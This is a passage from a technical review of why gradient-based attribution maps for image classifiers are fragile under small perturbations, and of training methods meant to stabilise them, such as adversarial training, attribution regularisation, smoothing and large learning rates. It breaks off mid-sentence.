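where $w_j$ holds the weights into neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is its weight in the output. This is a mixture of fixed directions, and the proportions change as the input makes some neurons more responsive and others less.

The two-layer model also helps explain why the prediction can stay the same. If the weight vectors are orthogonal, the step that changes the gradient most points along the weights of one neuron, the one with the largest $|v_j\,g''|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The step that changes the output most points along the gradient, which generally mixes all the neurons. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and concluded that the directions in which an attribution is vulnerable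 can be orthogonal to those in which the prediction is vulnerable.

The one-neuron model still shows the effect of dimension. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and its $d$ entries are equal in size. Changing every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves $w^\top x$ by $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is $388\,\epsilon$ for a 224-by-224 colour image. If the signs are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the typical movement is only $\epsilon$. A well-chosen perturbation can therefore move $w^\top x$ much further than random noise of the same size per feature.

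### Creases in ReLU networks

The argument so far assumes smooth functions. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU network has linear pieces joined at creases, where the gradient can jump. For example, with $x_2$ fixed, the model $2\max(0, x_1) + x_2$ has the gradient $(2, 1)$ at $x_1 = 0.001$ and $(0, 1)$ at $x_1 = -0.001$, although the output differs by only 0.002 and the Hessian is zero at both points.

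These jumps can produce the sharp fluctuations that SmoothGrad is meant to average out. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether such noise reflects real features of the model or comes from the limits of the attribution method. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the input gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and that the difference comes from the network itself. This seems right, but a gradient that holds only for imperceptibly small changes to the input is a poor guide to what the model relies on.

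Creases cause a practical problem for attacks. A search that follows the gradient of the attribution has no direction to follow inside a linear piece, because the attribution is constant there. One solution, already described, is to search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU:

$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The slope goes from 0 to 1 gradually, over a width of roughly $1/\beta$. The second derivative has a maximum value of $\beta/4$, so a larger $\beta$ approximates ReLU more closely and makes the bend sharper. A smaller $\beta$ makes the model smoother, and one of the remedies discussed later uses this.

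The other solution is to explain the log-probability of the predicted class instead of its logit, as do Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. With logits $z_k$ and class probabilities $p_k$, the gradient for class $c$ is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k\, \nabla z_k .$$

Within a linear piece, each $\nabla z_k$ is constant but the probabilities vary smoothly, so the attribution does too, and a search can follow its gradient. This gradient doesn't show where the next linear piece begins, and it shrinks as $p_c$ approaches 1 because the probabilities then hardly vary. An attack that follows it could miss a large jump in the attribution nearby and make the model look more stable than it is.

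### What the early attacks found

Experiments drew attention to the problem before most of this theory was developed. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly sampled 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and attacked the explanations of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. They tested the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through the network by comparing its activations with those for a reference input.

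One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest. Another, which produced the most visible changes, moved the attribution map's centre of mass as far as possible. A targeted attack raised the scores in a chosen region. By changing each pixel by at most 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, it moved the highlight from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, and the network still classified the image as a truck.

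Random noise with the same budget was far less effective than the attacks, but it still reduced the average top-1,000 overlap to below 30 per cent for all three methods. Near-ties and creases might explain this drop, but the dimension argument doesn't, because random signs mostly cancel. The noise didn't change the maps' overall shape much, which suggests that much of the lost overlap came from local reshuffling.

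Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack, which may be because the rises and falls in slope along the path largely cancel. In the ripple model with a baseline of zero, their score for $x_1$ is $x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_1)$, which never differs from $x_1$ by more than 0.01. Attributions for CIFAR-10 images were also more stable than those for ImageNet images, as expected from the dimension argument, although the two experiments used different networks.

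A stricter experiment largely answers the objection that confidence can fall a long way without changing the label. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set out to replace an attribution map with one of their choosing while holding all the network's outputs nearly constant. They minimised

$$\|I(x') - I^{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

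over the perturbed image $x'$, where $g$ is the vector of outputs and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalises changes in them. For each run they picked two ImageNet images at random, took the attribution map of one as the target, and perturbed the other.

The experiment used 100 images for each of six explanation methods, with VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The perturbed images looked very similar to the originals, yet their attribution maps closely resembled the target maps, so a picture of a dog could have the map of a cat. Every image kept its class, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001, so a change in the prediction is unlikely to explain the new maps. In one demonstration, the new map was a written message announcing the manipulation. The attack also worked on three other architectures.

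### Turning along a contour

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A contour line on a hillside joins points at the same height, and the steepest way up is always at right angles to it. Where the contour bends sharply, the uphill direction turns sharply too. In a model, the contour corresponds to a level set, which is the set of inputs with the same output, and the uphill direction corresponds to the gradient.

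To measure the turning, they divide the gradient by its length, which gives a unit vector $n(x)$. They then prove, for two nearby points $p$ and $p_0$ on the same level set of a softplus network,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\, d(p, p_0).$$

Here $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path on the level set between $p$ and $p_0$. The principal curvatures of the level set are the rates at which $n$ turns along different directions, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the one with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights.

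The proof first bounds the Hessian by $\beta$ times a product of weight norms. It then shows that the curvature of the level set is the Hessian, restricted to directions along the level set, divided by the length of the gradient. Finally, it adds up the changes in the gradient's direction along the path. Because of the division, this direction can change quickly where the function is nearly flat, even if the Hessian is modest.

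The bound shows what makes an attribution fragile, but it can be very loose. On the ripple's level set, the largest curvature is about 64 and the path from $x_1 = 0$ to $x_1 = \pi/100$ is about 0.0475 long, so the bound allows a change of about 3. The actual change is 1.05, and two unit vectors cannot be more than 2 apart. For a ReLU network the bound is infinite because $\beta$ has no limit, although each jump in the gradient is finite. The theorem also covers only the gradient, but the attack also worked on methods that pass scores backwards by other rules.

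Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the curvature of the level set and the Hessian as equivalent up to normalisation, but the two differ in the one-neuron model. Its level sets are flat, so their curvature is zero, but its Hessian is nonzero. Only a change in the gradient's direction can alter the relative scores. The curvature of the level set reflects only such changes at constant output, while the Hessian also includes changes in the gradient's length.

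### Attention weights follow different rules

Some explanation methods for transformers use attention weights as attribution scores. An image transformer cuts a picture into patches, and its attention layers compute how much each patch draws on every other. A softmax turns these raw values into positive weights that sum to 1. The weights aren't slopes of the output, so the output's Hessian doesn't determine how much they change.

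Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is **entropy**, $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$ for weights $a_i$. It is zero when all the weight is on one patch and highest when the weight is spread evenly. In Proposition 2, they state that the largest possible change in a layer's weights shrinks as the layer's minimum attainable entropy rises. With two patches and a minimum entropy of zero, the weights can go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of 1.41. If the minimum is the entropy of $(0.6, 0.4)$, the largest possible change is from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$, a distance of 0.28. If the minimum equals the maximum possible entropy, the weights must be even and cannot change.

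The proof compares sets of possible weights without using the size of the perturbation, so it bounds how far the weights could ever move but gives little information about how they respond to a small step. The ranking can also change when entropy is high. A change from $(0.51, 0.49)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$ is a distance of only 0.03, but it reverses the order.

Experiments on image transformers trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, support the claim that attention behaves differently. The table shows the average change under attack, and lower values mean greater stability. Attention rollout combines the attention weights across layers.

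| Training | Input gradient | Attention rollout | Average entropy (maximum 5.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.12 | 5.26 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.08 | 0.30 | 5.02 |
| Large learning rate | 0.07 | 0.35 | 5.03 |
| Training on perturbed images | 0.08 | 0.10 | 5.27 |

Both the penalty and the large learning rate made the gradient more stable, made attention rollout much less stable, and lowered entropy. The explanation fits the CIFAR-10 results less well. Average entropy there after ordinary training was 4.1588, almost the maximum, so the attention weights should barely have been able to change. Yet the score for raw attention was 0.91, and a large learning rate reduced it to 0.00 with almost no change in entropy. Rescaling the maps before comparing them might magnify tiny differences, but in that case entropy alone cannot explain the scores.

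Mehrpanah and colleagues also removed the softmax normalisation to test whether it was responsible. Without it, a large learning rate improved attention rollout on Imagenette from 0.29 to 0.17 but worsened a method that combines attention with gradients from 0.73 to 1.01. The improvements appeared with only one of the activation functions they tried. Normalisation is a plausible part of the explanation, but the evidence that entropy governs the stability of attention is much weaker than the evidence linking curvature to the stability of gradients.

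## How does training against worst-case perturbations stabilise attributions?

A model's curvature depends on its weights, so training can reduce it. The most direct way is to attack the attribution of every training example and add the resulting change to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{Dist}\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

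Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\ell$ for the classification loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training examples. $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalises instability. Researchers call this a min-max objective because training adjusts the weights to minimise the same quantity that the attack maximises by choosing perturbations.

If the attribution is the input gradient, the inner maximum is roughly the largest value of $\|H\delta\|$ within the budget, so the extra term penalises curvature in the worst direction. In the ripple model, suppose the data follow $x_1 + x_2 + 0.01\sin(100\,x_1)$ and training can adjust only the height $A$ of the model's own ripple. With a budget of half a ripple's length, an attack changes the score of $x_1$ by about $164A$ on average. The mean squared error is $\tfrac12(A - 0.01)^2$, so with weight $\lambda$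 on the extra term, the best height is $A = 0.01 - 164\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.00006 flattens the ripple completely, which raises the error to only 0.00005. The extra term does not affect the slopes of the plane, because they are constant and no attack can change them.

The penalty would affect a real interaction in the same way. In the loan model, the slope for savings varies because the model multiplies savings by income, and a large enough $\lambda$ would shrink that product.

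### One training step and its cost

Each training step begins by holding the weights fixed and searching for a perturbed input $x^\star$, much as an attribution attack does. It then holds $x^\star$ fixed and updates the weights by gradient descent on the whole objective. The next batch of examples needs a new search because the weights have changed.

Both halves of the step differentiate an attribution. For gradient-based methods the attribution is already a derivative, so the training needs second derivatives.

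This training takes much more computation than ordinary training. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on MNIST with 40 search steps per update. They approximated integrated gradients with 10 gradients in each search step and 50 in the weight update. Each update therefore needed 450 gradients per example, compared with one in ordinary training, and most of the 450 had to be differentiated again. They also ran 100,000 updates instead of 25,000, so by this rough count the training used 1,800 times as many gradients. On a dataset of traffic signs, they reduced the search to 7 steps of 5 gradients each, or 85 gradients per example including the weight update.

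### Robust Attribution Regularization

The objective used by Chen, Wu and colleagues differs from the general form in one respect. Instead of computing two attributions and comparing them, it applies integrated gradients once, along the path from the original input to the perturbed one:

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\epsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{\ell_y}(x, x')\big).$$

The set $N(x,\epsilon)$ contains the inputs within the budget, and the function being explained is the loss for the correct label. The scores therefore divide the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the features, and $s$ measures the overall size of the scores.

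These scores would exactly equal the change in the attribution if integrated gradients for $x'$ followed a path from the baseline to $x$ and then to $x'$. In practice, the path is a straight line from the baseline to $x'$, so the training controls a quantity closely related to the maps that people see, rather than the maps themselves.

The choice of $s$ matters a great deal. If $s$ simply adds up the scores and $\lambda = 1$, completeness makes the sum equal to the change in loss, and the objective collapses:

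$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y;\theta) - \ell(x,y;\theta)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x',y;\theta).$$

This is ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst perturbed copy of each example. Madry and colleagues had proposed it to protect predictions. Training a model to keep its predictions under attack therefore also gives some control over its attributions.

That control is weak because scores can cancel. If one feature contributes $+5$ to the change in loss and another contributes $-4.9$, their sum is 0.1, so adversarial training barely penalises them. The $\ell_1$ norm, which adds absolute values, gives 9.9. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested two training objectives that use this norm. IG-NORM adds it to the loss on the clean input, while IG-SUM-NORM combines it with adversarial training by adding it to the loss on the perturbed input.

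Cancellation needs more than one layer. In a one-layer model with a convex, non-decreasing loss, each feature's weight determines which direction raises the loss, and the worst perturbation moves the feature by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Every contribution then has the same sign, so the sum of the contributions equals their $\ell_1$ norm. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that adversarial training and attribution training are equivalent in this case, which includes logistic regression.

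They tested deeper networks using Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on integrated gradients. The table gives the average top-$k$ overlap as a percentage, with $k = 1000$ for Flower (flower photographs) and $k = 100$ for the other datasets. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
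|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6 | 62.6 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0 | 46.1 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| GTSRB | 54.2 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Flower | 8.1 | 55.9 | 64.7 | 66.3 |

Both versions beat adversarial training on all four datasets, but adversarial training alone accounts for much of the improvement. On Flower, it accounts for about 48 of the 58 percentage points that IG-SUM-NORM gains, though on Fashion-MNIST it accounts for only 7 of 33. The advantage is also less consistent than Chen, Wu and colleagues claim, because IG-NORM has a slightly lower Kendall correlation than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and Flower (0.759 against 0.778). The Flower test set has only 136 images, so small differences there mean little.

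The IG-NORM objective was hard to optimise. When training on MNIST stopped, the classification loss was about 1, but the attribution term was between 10 and 20. Training was unstable for deeper networks and did not converge when $\lambda$ was too large. Chen, Wu and colleagues suspect either that the second derivatives are numerically unreliable or that the architectures are unsuited to stable attributions. Their results may therefore understate what the objective could achieve.

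Two follow-ups widened the idea. *FAR* (2020) sets out two generic training objectives, covering attributions and predictions, and derives the earlier methods from them. It compares attributions by Kendall correlation or top-k overlap for perturbations within an $\ell_p$ budget. These measures are closer to what users read, but rankings have no useful gradient, so training needs surrogate losses. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) also treats attribution training as an extension of adversarial training, and notes that integrated gradients still satisfy all their axioms because only the model changes.

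Robust Attribution Regularization and FAR are now mostly of historical interest. The 2026 comparison of training methods by Mehrpanah and colleagues includes ordinary adversarial training but neither of these objectives.

### What ordinary adversarial training achieves

In that comparison, adversarial training reduced the attack's effect on the direction of a ResNet-50's gradient from 0.61 to 0.21, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 78 per cent against 77. The version that Mehrpanah and colleagues used needs two forward and two backward passes per update, where ordinary training needs one of each. This takes far less computation than attacking the attribution itself, because the search only has to differentiate the loss.

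In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found that adversarial training made attribution maps sparser and more similar, by SSIM, to the maps of the same images with added random noise. They trained image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with and without adversarial training, and compared the attributions on 1,000 test images per dataset that all the models classified correctly. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all the score.

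However, relative output stability got worse, which for this measure means higher values. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training, explanations can still fluctuate even when the logits barely change.

Their remedy is to smooth the network's internal feature maps, the grids of activations that each layer passes to the next. After the first block of layers, a fixed 3-by-3 Gaussian filter blurs each map $A$. A learned layer then mixes the blurred maps, and the block adds the result back to the original:

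$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A) = A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big).$$

The blur dampens rapid variation between neighbouring positions, which would otherwise feed into the input gradient. Adding the original back preserves detail. The network with this block in place then goes through adversarial training as before.

| Dataset and explanation method | Gini: ordinary / adversarial / smoothed | Relative output stability: ordinary / adversarial / smoothed |
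|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| Imagenette, gradient | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| Imagenette, integrated gradients | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

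Smoothing keeps nearly all the sparsity and improves output stability in every row, but never restores it to the level of ordinary training. It recovers about two thirds of the lost stability for the gradient on Fashion-MNIST and almost none for the gradient on CIFAR-10. Some of these differences are too small to trust without error bars. A second table in the same paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for the smoothed model with integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, which would put it ahead of ordinary training.

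The type and position of the filter also affect stability. On Imagenette, a mean filter gives 2.52 for the gradient and 5.03 for integrated gradients, both better than ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, the same filter makes integrated gradients less stable than adversarial training alone does (10.18 against 9.19). On CIFAR-10, placing the Gaussian filter after the second or third block is no better than leaving it out.

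It is also unclear how much adversarial training reduces stability. The training is meant to make outputs change less, which shrinks the denominator of relative output stability, the change in the logits. If a perturbation changes the attribution half as much as before but the logits only a quarter as much, the score doubles, indicating lower stability. Sparser maps could also inflate the numerator, because they contain more scores near zero. The measured decline could therefore occur even in a model whose attributions have become more stable in absolute terms.

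Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to each rate 60 gradient maps from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced them.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Makes the viewer trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

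Participants described the ordinary maps as noisy and those from adversarially trained models as sharper but incomplete. Most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06. The study didn't show participants how the maps changed under perturbation, so it measured how convincing the maps looked rather than their stability or correctness.

### Stable against which attack?

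An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case. Training on the perturbations it finds may also make the model stable in those directions but leave it fragile in others. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, warn that large models tend to learn the patterns in the attacks themselves. The experiments of Chen, Wu and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they test each model with the same budget and explanation method as in training, although the test attack has a different target.

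Ghitu and colleagues compare three ways to handle the inner maximum. Their aim is narrower than general stability, since they want models to ignore shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. In DecoyMNIST, for example, a grey patch in the corner of each digit image gives away the label during training and is meaningless at test time. A mask $M$ marks such features with 1 and the others with 0. The objective is

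$$\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon} \big\| M \odot \nabla f(x + M\odot\xi) \big\|_2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. Only the masked features move, and the penalty is the largest gradient they receive anywhere in the neighbourhood. An earlier method, "right for the right reasons", penalises this gradient at the training point alone, so the model can have a small slope there and a large one just beside it.

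Keeping the masked gradient small also keeps it stable. If its length never exceeds $g$ in the neighbourhood, it can change by at most $2g$ there. Moving the masked features by a distance $\epsilon$ can then change the output by at most $g\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser version of this output bound by claiming that a small gradient implies a small Hessian. The ripple model is a counterexample, since its slopes can stay the same while its curvature grows without limit, but the output bound doesn't depend on their claim.

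Random sampling, the simplest of the three treatments, draws several perturbations and keeps the worst. Adversarial search looks for a bad perturbation step by step, as in the training described above. Both can miss the true maximum. The certified version calculates an upper bound on the maximum. It replaces each masked feature with an interval and propagates the intervals forward and backward through the network to get lower and upper bounds on every entry of the gradient. In the loan model, if income lies between 0.37 and 0.43, the slope for savings lies between 0.52 and 0.58.

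The certified limits hold for every perturbation in the budget, so the model cannot overfit to a particular attack. However, the limits are loose because interval arithmetic does not account for how quantities vary together. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the computed range of $x - x$ is −1 to 1, although its value is always 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

As Ghitu and colleagues describe them, the objective and its implementation don't match. The objective penalises the size of the gradient, but the formulas for random sampling and the certified bound calculate the largest *change* in the gradient. A linear model that relied entirely on the grey patch would have a large masked gradient that didn't change under perturbation.

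They compare the trained models using a measure of fragility, also written $\delta$ but unrelated to the perturbation $\delta$ used earlier. They define it as a limit on how far the gradient can move within the neighbourhood, but the values in their results match a more specific quantity, the average width of the certified interval for the gradient of the masked features. Lower values are better, but a high value can result from a loose bound as well as a fragile model. In the table, "earlier combination" means the point penalty plus a penalty on changes in the output. DecoyDERM and ISIC contain images of skin lesions, and Plant contains microscope images of leaves.

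| Dataset | Ordinary | Point penalty | Earlier combination | Random sampling | Adversarial search | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | 497.44 | 4.35 | 3.43 | 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.93 |
| DecoyDERM | 6742.41 | 5762.81 | 2892.32 | 3790.20 | 3504.75 | 1.30 |
| ISIC | 0.423 | 0.002 | 2.878 | 1.392 | 0.400 | 0.901 |
| Plant | 4011.40 | 4519.85 | 1105.28 | 1285.71 | 1787.99 | 89.38 |

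On DecoyMNIST the methods rank as hoped, but the point penalty achieves most of the reduction without any worst-case search. On DecoyDERM and Plant, the earlier combination beats both random sampling and adversarial search, and on Plant random sampling beats adversarial search. The certified version does much better than the others on both of these datasets, partly because its training minimises almost the same quantity that the table reports.

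The pattern does not hold on ISIC, where the certified model is more fragile than the ordinary one and the model trained with the point penalty is by far the least fragile. The point-penalty model's gradient also hardly varies for the relevant features, and its average accuracy is 72.5 per cent, against 82.0 per cent for ordinary training, so it has probably stopped responding to much of the image. Random sampling has the best accuracy on the hardest group of images, 78.2 per cent, and the highest $\delta$ of the three new variants.

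The DecoyMNIST row is some evidence against the objection about overfitting. After training with adversarial search, the value for the masked features is 2.02. Certified intervals cover every perturbation in the budget, so the model is stable on those features against more than the attack used in training. The certified version is still more accurate on the hardest group, at 94.7 per cent, compared with 89.5 for adversarial search and 88.9 for random sampling. But on the features outside the mask its $\delta$ is 39.4, against about 6 for the other two, so its attributions as a whole may be less stable than theirs.

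The case for certified training is strongest for small networks. The DecoyMNIST model has a single hidden layer, and Ghitu and colleagues found that the certified version's accuracy fell rapidly when they changed the network's size, though its $\delta$ stayed close to zero. For ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, they report results only for random sampling and adversarial search.

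## Can a smoother model give stable attributions at lower cost?

Training can lower input curvature without generating adversarial examples, for example by changing the activation function, penalising an estimate of the curvature or raising the learning rate.

### Softer bends and smaller weights

Replacing ReLU with softplus, $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, removes the jumps in a network's gradient. The first two derivatives of softplus are

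$$\operatorname{softplus}_\beta'(z) = s, \qquad \operatorname{softplus}_\beta''(z) = \beta\, s(1-s),$$

where $s = 1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$. The product $s(1-s)$ is largest when $s = \tfrac12$, which is why the second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. For a two-layer network with weights $w_j$ into each neuron and $v_j$ out of it, this gives

$$\|H\| \le \frac{\beta}{4}\sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\|^2 .$$

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a bound of this kind for deeper networks. The bound depends on the norms of the weights and the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. Reducing $\beta$ or the size of the weights lowers it.

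The bound falls with $\beta$ only if the weights don't grow to compensate, and training can make them grow. Since $v\operatorname{softplus}_\beta(w^\top x) = \tfrac{v}{\beta}\operatorname{softplus}_1(\beta w^\top x)$, changing $\beta$ doesn't change which functions a network can represent. Choosing a small $\beta$ before training therefore doesn't limit curvature by itself, though it probably makes smooth functions easier to reach from the usual starting weights.

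Swapping the activation after training lowers the bound because the weights are fixed, but it also changes the model's outputs. At $z = 0$, ReLU returns 0 and softplus with $\beta = 1$ returns 0.69, and such shifts accumulate from layer to layer. This can be avoided by keeping ReLU for the prediction and using softplus only for the attribution, although the attribution then describes a smoothed copy of the network rather than the network that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ brought the attributions of manipulated images back towards the originals, with results comparable to SmoothGrad's and much less computation. In a one-layer network, the slope of softplus is the average slope of ReLU over random noise with a spread of about $1.7/\beta$, so one gradient replaces an average over many noisy samples.

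**Weight decay** adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss and needs no extra passes through the network. In the two-layer network, cutting every weight by 10 per cent lowers the bound on the Hessian by 27 per cent, but it also lowers the corresponding bound on the gradient by 19 per cent, so the scores may shrink almost as fast as their rate of change. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that weight decay affected curvature much less than the learning rate did.

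### Estimating curvature from two gradients

Penalising the Hessian directly looks impractical for images, because computing all of it takes one backward pass per input feature. A finite difference avoids this. It compares the gradients at two nearby points:

$$\frac{\|H(x)\,\delta\|}{\|\delta\|} \approx \frac{\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\|}{\|\delta\|} .$$

In the loan model, raising savings by 0.01 and lowering income by 0.01 changes the gradient from $(0.55, 0.50, 0.30)$ to $(0.54, 0.51, 0.30)$. The input and the gradient both change by 0.014, so the estimate is 1, which is also the true norm of the Hessian. But if $\delta$ changes only age, the gradient doesn't change and the estimate is 0.

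A single finite difference therefore measures curvature in one direction and can miss the direction of greatest curvature. If training draws a new random direction each time, the average of the squared estimate is the sum of the squared entries of $H$ divided by the number of features. Penalising that average makes the model smoother overall, but can leave a few sharply curved directions because they contribute little to the average.

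The step size also matters in a ReLU network. The estimate is zero if the step stays inside a linear piece, but it can be very large if the step crosses a boundary between pieces, as the local Lipschitz estimate can. This is useful because the exact Hessian does not capture these boundaries.

Chen and colleagues count two extra backward passes per training example for this estimate, one for each gradient, which is far fewer than a worst-case search needs. Their count slightly understates the computation the penalty requires, because the weight update must also differentiate through the two gradients.

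### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

The eigenvalues of the Hessian measure curvature along perpendicular directions, and the one with the largest absolute value limits how much a small step can change the gradient. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, propose Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which adds the largest eigenvalue to the training loss.

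They use the Hessian of the classification loss, because the Hessian of a ReLU network's logits is zero inside each linear piece. The gradient of the loss there is $W(p - y)$, where the columns of $W$ are the input gradients of the logits, $p$ holds the class probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Only $p$ varies within the piece, which leads to

$$\tilde H = W\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W^\top .$$

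This matrix has a row and a column for every input feature, but its rank is at most the number of classes. Wang and colleagues write it as $BB^\top$ and compute the eigenvalues of $B^\top B$ instead, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For CIFAR-10, this replaces a matrix of 9.4 million entries with one of 100. Computing $W$ normally takes one backward pass per class, which is manageable for 10 classes but slow for the 1,000 in ImageNet.

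The formula leaves out the creases, and this matters most when there are two classes. In that case the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_1 = (1 - p_1)\,(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2).$$

With two classes, only the factor $1 - p_1$ varies within a linear piece, so all the scores grow or shrink together and their order cannot change. The order can change only at a crease, where $\tilde H$ gives no information. The largest eigenvalue is $p_1(1-p_1)\,\|\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2\|^2$, so a model can also lower the penalty by becoming more confident. Moving from a probability of 0.5 to 0.99 reduces it by a factor of about 25 with no change in the logits' slopes. With more than two classes, the order can change within a piece, so the penalty is more relevant.

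Wang and colleagues tested SSR on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-20. The last two columns of the table show the cosine distance between the original and attacked attributions, summed over budgets from 2 to 16 pixel values, so lower numbers mean more stable attributions.

| Training | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not given | not given | 0.70 | 0.60 |
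| SSR | 0.18 | 81.2% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Adversarial training | 0.24 | 82.9% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| IG-NORM | 0.44 | 49.5% | 0.12 | 0.06 |

SSR was faster than the two worst-case methods and gave clearly more stable attributions than ordinary training. IG-NORM's scores are far better, but its model classified only half of its own training images correctly, so the scores are weak evidence of what a usable model could achieve.

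The comparison with adversarial training is unfair because the training perturbations were much smaller than those in the test. They had an $\ell_2$ length of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is less than 0.005 per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacks in the test changed values by up to 16. Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training gave much more stable attributions when they rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1. SSR also lowered training accuracy, which fell from 81 to 62 per cent as they raised the weight on the penalty from 0.3 to 0.9.

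### Raising the learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues propose training with a learning rate close to the edge of stability, the point beyond which training diverges. Their method adds nothing to the loss.

Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12\lambda\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is a single weight and $\lambda$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and training leaves the minimum. Large learning rates therefore favour flat minima. Training can settle in minima with curvature up to 400 at a learning rate of 0.005, but only up to 4 at a rate of 0.5.

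But $\lambda$ is curvature with respect to the weights, and attributions depend on slopes with respect to the input. A single neuron $g(w^\top x)$ shows how the two are connected. Its gradient is $g'x$ with respect to the weights and $g'w$ with respect to the input, so

$$\|\nabla_x g\|^2 = \frac{\|w\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\,\|\nabla_w g\|^2 .$$

If the weights don't grow, making the output less sensitive to them also makes it less sensitive to the input. For a deep network, a quantity $c(x)$, summed over the layers, takes the place of $\|x\|^2/\|w\|^2$. Combining two earlier results gives the chain

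$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{c(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{tr}(G_\theta)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{\eta\,c(x)} .$$

Here $G_x$ is the part of the input Hessian that consists of products of first derivatives, and $G_\theta$ is the corresponding part of the weight Hessian. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the eigenvalues.

Proposition 1 concludes that a larger learning rate leads, on average, to a smaller largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. It assumes that:

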